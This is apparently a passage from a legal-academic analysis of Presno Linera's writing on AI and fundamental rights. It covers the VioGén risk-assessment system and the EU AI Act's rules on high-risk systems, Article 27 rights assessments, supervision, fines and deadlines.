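Proportionality in the strict sense requires that the benefit justify the burden. Presno Linera finds the balance fair because each prediction is valid only for a short time, the measures match the danger the prediction indicates, and specialists supervise the process.

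He qualifies all three answers because a rigorous assessment would need more information about VioGén's method than the ministry publishes, especially how much weight each type of data has and how the program combines them. He thinks the system lacks accountability, transparency and explainability.

The reservation is more serious than he allows. A measure based on a risk level is suitable only if that level is roughly right, and he gives no error rates. On necessity, he does not compare VioGén with alternatives such as the unaided judgement of experienced officers or a greater effort to protect the woman directly. His point about short-lived predictions is sound, but the records last longer. The system held 675,698 inactive cases in September 2023, and under the current protocol the police can reactivate them at any time. They delete a case only after a final acquittal or a definitive dismissal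 of the charges, or once the sentence has been served and the legal period for clearing the criminal record has passed.

The test also covers only the rights of the man, who is burdened when the risk level is set too high. The woman's rights are at stake too, because she may be killed if the level is set too low, and most criticism of VioGén concerns that error. Presno Linera's 2022 theory holds that rights oblige the state to protect people as well as to leave them alone, so he could have applied a second test to VioGén from the woman's side.

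### Evidence from audits and the new VioGén

*Policía predictiva*, by Martínez, García and colleagues, reports that, according to the few data available, using VioGén reduces repeat violence against women. It adds that outside researchers cannot check the system properly for discrimination because the ministry reveals too little about the algorithm. The larger Valencia study, which Martínez Garay coordinated, had the same difficulty. Some of its information came under confidentiality agreements, so the researchers could not publish all of it.

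Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, points out that VioGén had rated many of the women who were later killed at medium or low risk. In 2026 the Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, reported that three of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners had been rated low risk. It asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. The regional government is a political opponent of the national one, and four cases are very few, but they fit Morondo Taramundi's finding.

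These deaths show that a low rating does not mean a woman is safe, but not that VioGén sorts cases badly. In September 2023 the two lowest levels held 67,400 cases and the two highest held 891. Even if each woman in the top two levels had been ten times as likely to be killed as each woman in the bottom two, there would have been between seven and eight deaths at the bottom for every one at the top. The deaths are also harder to interpret because a woman whom the police guard closely may survive as a result. To judge the system, researchers would need the rates of serious violence at each level and the measures the police took.

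The ministry has responded to part of the problem. It introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and a new protocol followed in mid-2025. The protocol abolishes the level "no apparent risk", which covered nearly four in ten active cases in 2023, and makes "low" the lowest level. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges that some of the "no apparent risk" cases had ended in assaults, a few of them serious. The protocol also provides for alerting judges and prosecutors to cases that could turn deadly. Renaming a level does not by itself make the prediction more accurate, but an officer is less likely to dismiss a case marked "low" than one marked as no risk.

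The number of cases the police monitor also rose 22.3% in a year, to 101,962 in 2024, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. The larger caseload makes it harder to rely on a trained officer to take the final decision, a safeguard that both Presno Linera and the ministry stress. Martínez Cristóbal argues from legal and institutional documents that officials tend to defer to the algorithm, partly out of habit and partly because the institution rewards caution. He concludes that the human oversight the AI Act requires is ineffective in practice.

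Officers also influence the result before the program calculates anything. Farías Pereira argues that criminal law has built up stereotypes of victims, and that these can affect what the police ask and record. A woman who seems calm or angry rather than frightened may therefore get a lower score, and changing the formula would not correct this.

Outsiders know which questions the police ask. The Eticas Foundation's *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit from outside the ministry, reproduces the form in an appendix. But in 2023 Presno Linera asked for the weight of each answer. The three annexes to the 2025 protocol cover the care of victims, police protection and personal safety plans, but not the formula.

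## High-risk systems and the assessment of effects on rights

The AI Act's high-risk category will affect far more people than its bans, because employers, banks, schools and public offices may lawfully use high-risk AI in decisions about people. Presno Linera concentrates on what providers must build into these systems. He says less about how a system is classified as high-risk or what the organisations that use it must do.

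### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already requires an independent body to check, such as lifts and many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections. Cotino Hueso, in Aba and colleagues, counts up to 25 specific purposes in the annex.

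In the Commission's 2021 proposal, every use on the list was automatically high-risk. Parliament and the Council both wanted a filter. Presno Linera mentions in 2023 that a listed system would count only if it posed a "significant risk", but he does not discuss who would decide. Under Parliament's version, a provider who thought its system harmless had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. The final Article 6 leaves the decision to the provider, who may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it only:

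- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepares the ground for a later assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider who relies on the filter must document its reasons before selling the system and, under the text adopted in 2024, register it in an EU database.

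### What the Act demands of these systems

The provider must manage risks in a continuous cycle (Article 9). The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must check them for biases (Article 10). The system must keep automatic logs (Article 12). It must also come with clear instructions and be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its results (Article 13).

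Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result, decide not to use the system in a given case, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including defences against "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

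Presno Linera and Meuwese present these articles as the concrete form of seven ethical principles that a Commission expert group published in 2019. For instance, the first principle, human oversight, became Article 14. Presno Linera had called for this move from ethics to enforceable law in 2022.

José Tudela Aranda has less confidence in human oversight. He argues in Aba and colleagues that some human will almost always be involved, that this alone guarantees nothing, and that human intervention should lead to intervention by a public body. The Act partly meets this objection. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 14 requires a design that helps those people notice when they are relying too heavily on the system.

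Several of the duties in Presno Linera's 2023 article came from Parliament's amendments, and not all of them survived:

| Duty in the 2023 article | Origin | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Commission | Kept |
| Recording energy use and environmental impact | Parliament | Dropped for high-risk systems |
| Enabling users to explain decisions to those affected | Parliament | Dropped from Article 13, but Article 86 gives a right to an explanation |
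| Overseers with AI literacy, support and authority | Parliament, with a similar Council rule | Kept in substance, as a duty on deployers |
| Security "by design and by default" | Parliament | Wording dropped, general cybersecurity duty kept |
| Correcting bias that a system feeds back to itself | Commission | Kept |

The Act's remaining environmental provisions are weak. It asks standards bodies to work on energy use, encourages voluntary codes, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy those models consume. In his 2025 survey answers, Presno Linera warns that data centres use enormous amounts of water and electricity, but he does not mention that the environmental duty in Parliament's version was dropped.

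### The assessment under Article 27

Article 9 requires the provider to consider rights in general terms, before it knows who will use the system, while Article 27 requires certain deployers to consider them for their own use of it. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or social housing. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure.

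The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, by submitting a questionnaire based on a template from the EU's AI Office. If an impact assessment under data protection law already meets some of the requirements, the new assessment only adds what is missing. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database, although the entries for policing and migration are not public.

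Take a hypothetical example. A town council has enough emergency aid for 80 households and receives 300 applications. It buys a system that scores each application for urgency, using income, family size, housing and past contact with social services. Annex III lists the use of AI by public authorities to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The supplier might argue that the ranking is only preparatory, since a social worker takes the final decision, but the system profiles the applicants and so remains high-risk. The council's assessment might look like this:

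| What Article 27 requires | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | It ranks applications, and a social worker decides each one |
| Period and frequency of use | Once a month for two years |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their children, especially homeless people and recent migrants |
| Specific risks of harm to them | People with few past records may score too low, because the system learned from earlier awards |
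| Human oversight | A social worker can change any ranking and rereads a random sample of the lowest 100 |
| Measures if harm occurs | The council suspends the ranking, reviews the refusals and handles complaints through a named official |

The fifth row matters most in practice. A social worker may be able to override the system, but one who works down the list from the top until the money runs out will never see the mistakes at the bottom.

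The council could also complete every row honestly, record a serious risk to homeless applicants and still use the system. Article 27 requires a description of risks and responses but sets no level of risk at which the council must give up the system. The assessment does not make the ranking lawful either. Cotino Hueso points out in Aba and colleagues that the Act does not authorise the high-risk uses it regulates, so a national or EU law of sufficient quality has to authorise them.

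### What Presno Linera says about it

Neither Presno Linera's 2023 article nor his article with Meuwese discusses Article 27 at any length, and his later comments on it are favourable but brief.

Presno Linera discusses the assessment most fully in his answer to the survey's third question, on the theory of rights. There he returns to the 2019 judgment on parties' use of political data and derives from it a duty to strengthen safeguards against AI. The first safeguard he names is a prior assessment of high-risk systems, and he quotes the six elements of Article 27. In answer to the fifth question, on new guarantees for rights, he calls the assessment a sound idea that should work as "un sistema de prevención de lesiones" (a system for preventing violations). In his 2025 chapter he also approves of the assessment, giving the same quotation and no further argument.

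In these passages he writes as if the assessment applied to high-risk systems generally. He does not mention that most private deployers are exempt, or discuss who should check the results. His 2023 proportionality test of VioGén, which he called an "algorithmic impact assessment", was more demanding than Article 27, which he praises. One of its steps was necessity, but none of the six elements in Article 27 requires the deployer to consider whether it needs the system at all. Cotino Hueso reads such a requirement into the article, but the text does not contain it.

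### Objections to the filter and the assessment

In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked the EU to remove the filter in Article 6. They argued that providers would have an obvious interest in declaring their systems harmless. The main reply is that, without a filter, a program that spots duplicate job applications would be subject to the same requirements as one that rejects candidates. The rule on profiling also covers most systems that evaluate individuals, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. These are good reasons to have a filter, but weaker reasons to let providers apply it alone, because an authority has to find a misclassified system before it can act.

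The same month, more than 150 academics signed an appeal, organised by the Brussels Privacy Hub, urging the EU to keep Parliament's version of the rights assessment, which covered private companies as well as public bodies. Under the final Article 27, a supermarket chain can use AI to reject job applicants without assessing the effects on their rights. Defenders of the narrower rule can answer that the provider has already examined risks to rights, that data protection law will often require the supermarket to do its own assessment, and that small firms need relief from paperwork. But the provider cannot know how a particular employer will use its software, which is why Article 27 exists.

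The academics also objected to leaving deployers to assess themselves, although deployers know their own procedures best and data protection law also relies on self-assessment. They wanted independent authorities to take part in or audit the assessments, and the people affected to have a say. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or even reply, and the preamble only suggests consulting those affected. Parliament's text, again stricter, would have barred a deployer from using the system if it could not produce a plan to reduce the harms it had identified.

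Another critic, Raposo (2026), argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. On that view, extending Article 27 to every employer would make the problem worse.

### Who supervises

Presno Linera cites Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, as evidence that the country moved early. The agency advises and trains public bodies and companies, promotes test environments, inspects AI systems and can impose penalties. In his answer to question 5, he says it is reasonable to have a specialised body alongside the data protection agency because AI affects many rights besides data protection. He believes the courts already have enough tools, though judges may need training in AI.

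Presno Linera reports that the data protection agency acts with full independence from the public authorities, and that AESIA's statute gives it autonomy and "technical independence", but he does not comment on the difference. Cotino Hueso, however, argues in Aba and colleagues that a body whose work is so closely tied to fundamental rights needs a higher standard of independence than AESIA's rules now provide. This criticism matters because many of the deployers subject to Article 27 are public bodies. AESIA's statute also tasks it with promoting AI as well as reducing its risks.

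Some respondents wanted guarantees that go beyond supervision. Mario Hernández Ramos suggests considering a right to "algorithmic due process" that would also bind private parties. Francisco Balaguer Callejón would address the causes by making technology companies redesign the algorithms that fragment and radicalise public debate. Lucrecio Rebollo Delgado expects other AI systems to do much of the work of detecting and reversing violations, within a legal framework. Presno Linera's more cautious answer relies on existing courts, specialised agencies and prior assessment.

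### Fines, complaints and explanations

The fines in the final Act differ from those in Presno Linera's 2023 article, which followed Parliament's text. The maximum for a banned practice fell from €40 million to €35 million, while the alternative stayed at 7% of worldwide turnover. Most other breaches now carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, where Parliament had set €20 million or 4% for some and €10 million or 2% for the rest. The maximum for giving the authorities misleading information rose from €5 million to €7.5 million, while the alternative stayed at 1%. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, except for small and medium-sized firms, for which it is the lower.

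The €15 million fine applies to breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not to failure to carry out the rights assessment under Article 27. Any penalty for skipping the assessment therefore depends on national law. Each state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the town council might face no fine.

If the council refuses an applicant, she has two rights under the Act. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 85 lets her complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not oblige it to settle her case or overturn the refusal. She needs an ordinary administrative appeal or a court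 for that, and the explanation could be useful evidence there.

### When the duties apply

The duties for the uses in Annex III, including those in Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

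No deployer has yet had to carry out an Article 27 assessment, so Presno Linera's approval of it is based only on its wording. The 2024 text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. A council that starts using such a system to rank applicants for social aid before December 2027 could therefore continue for more than two years without assessing the effects on their rights.
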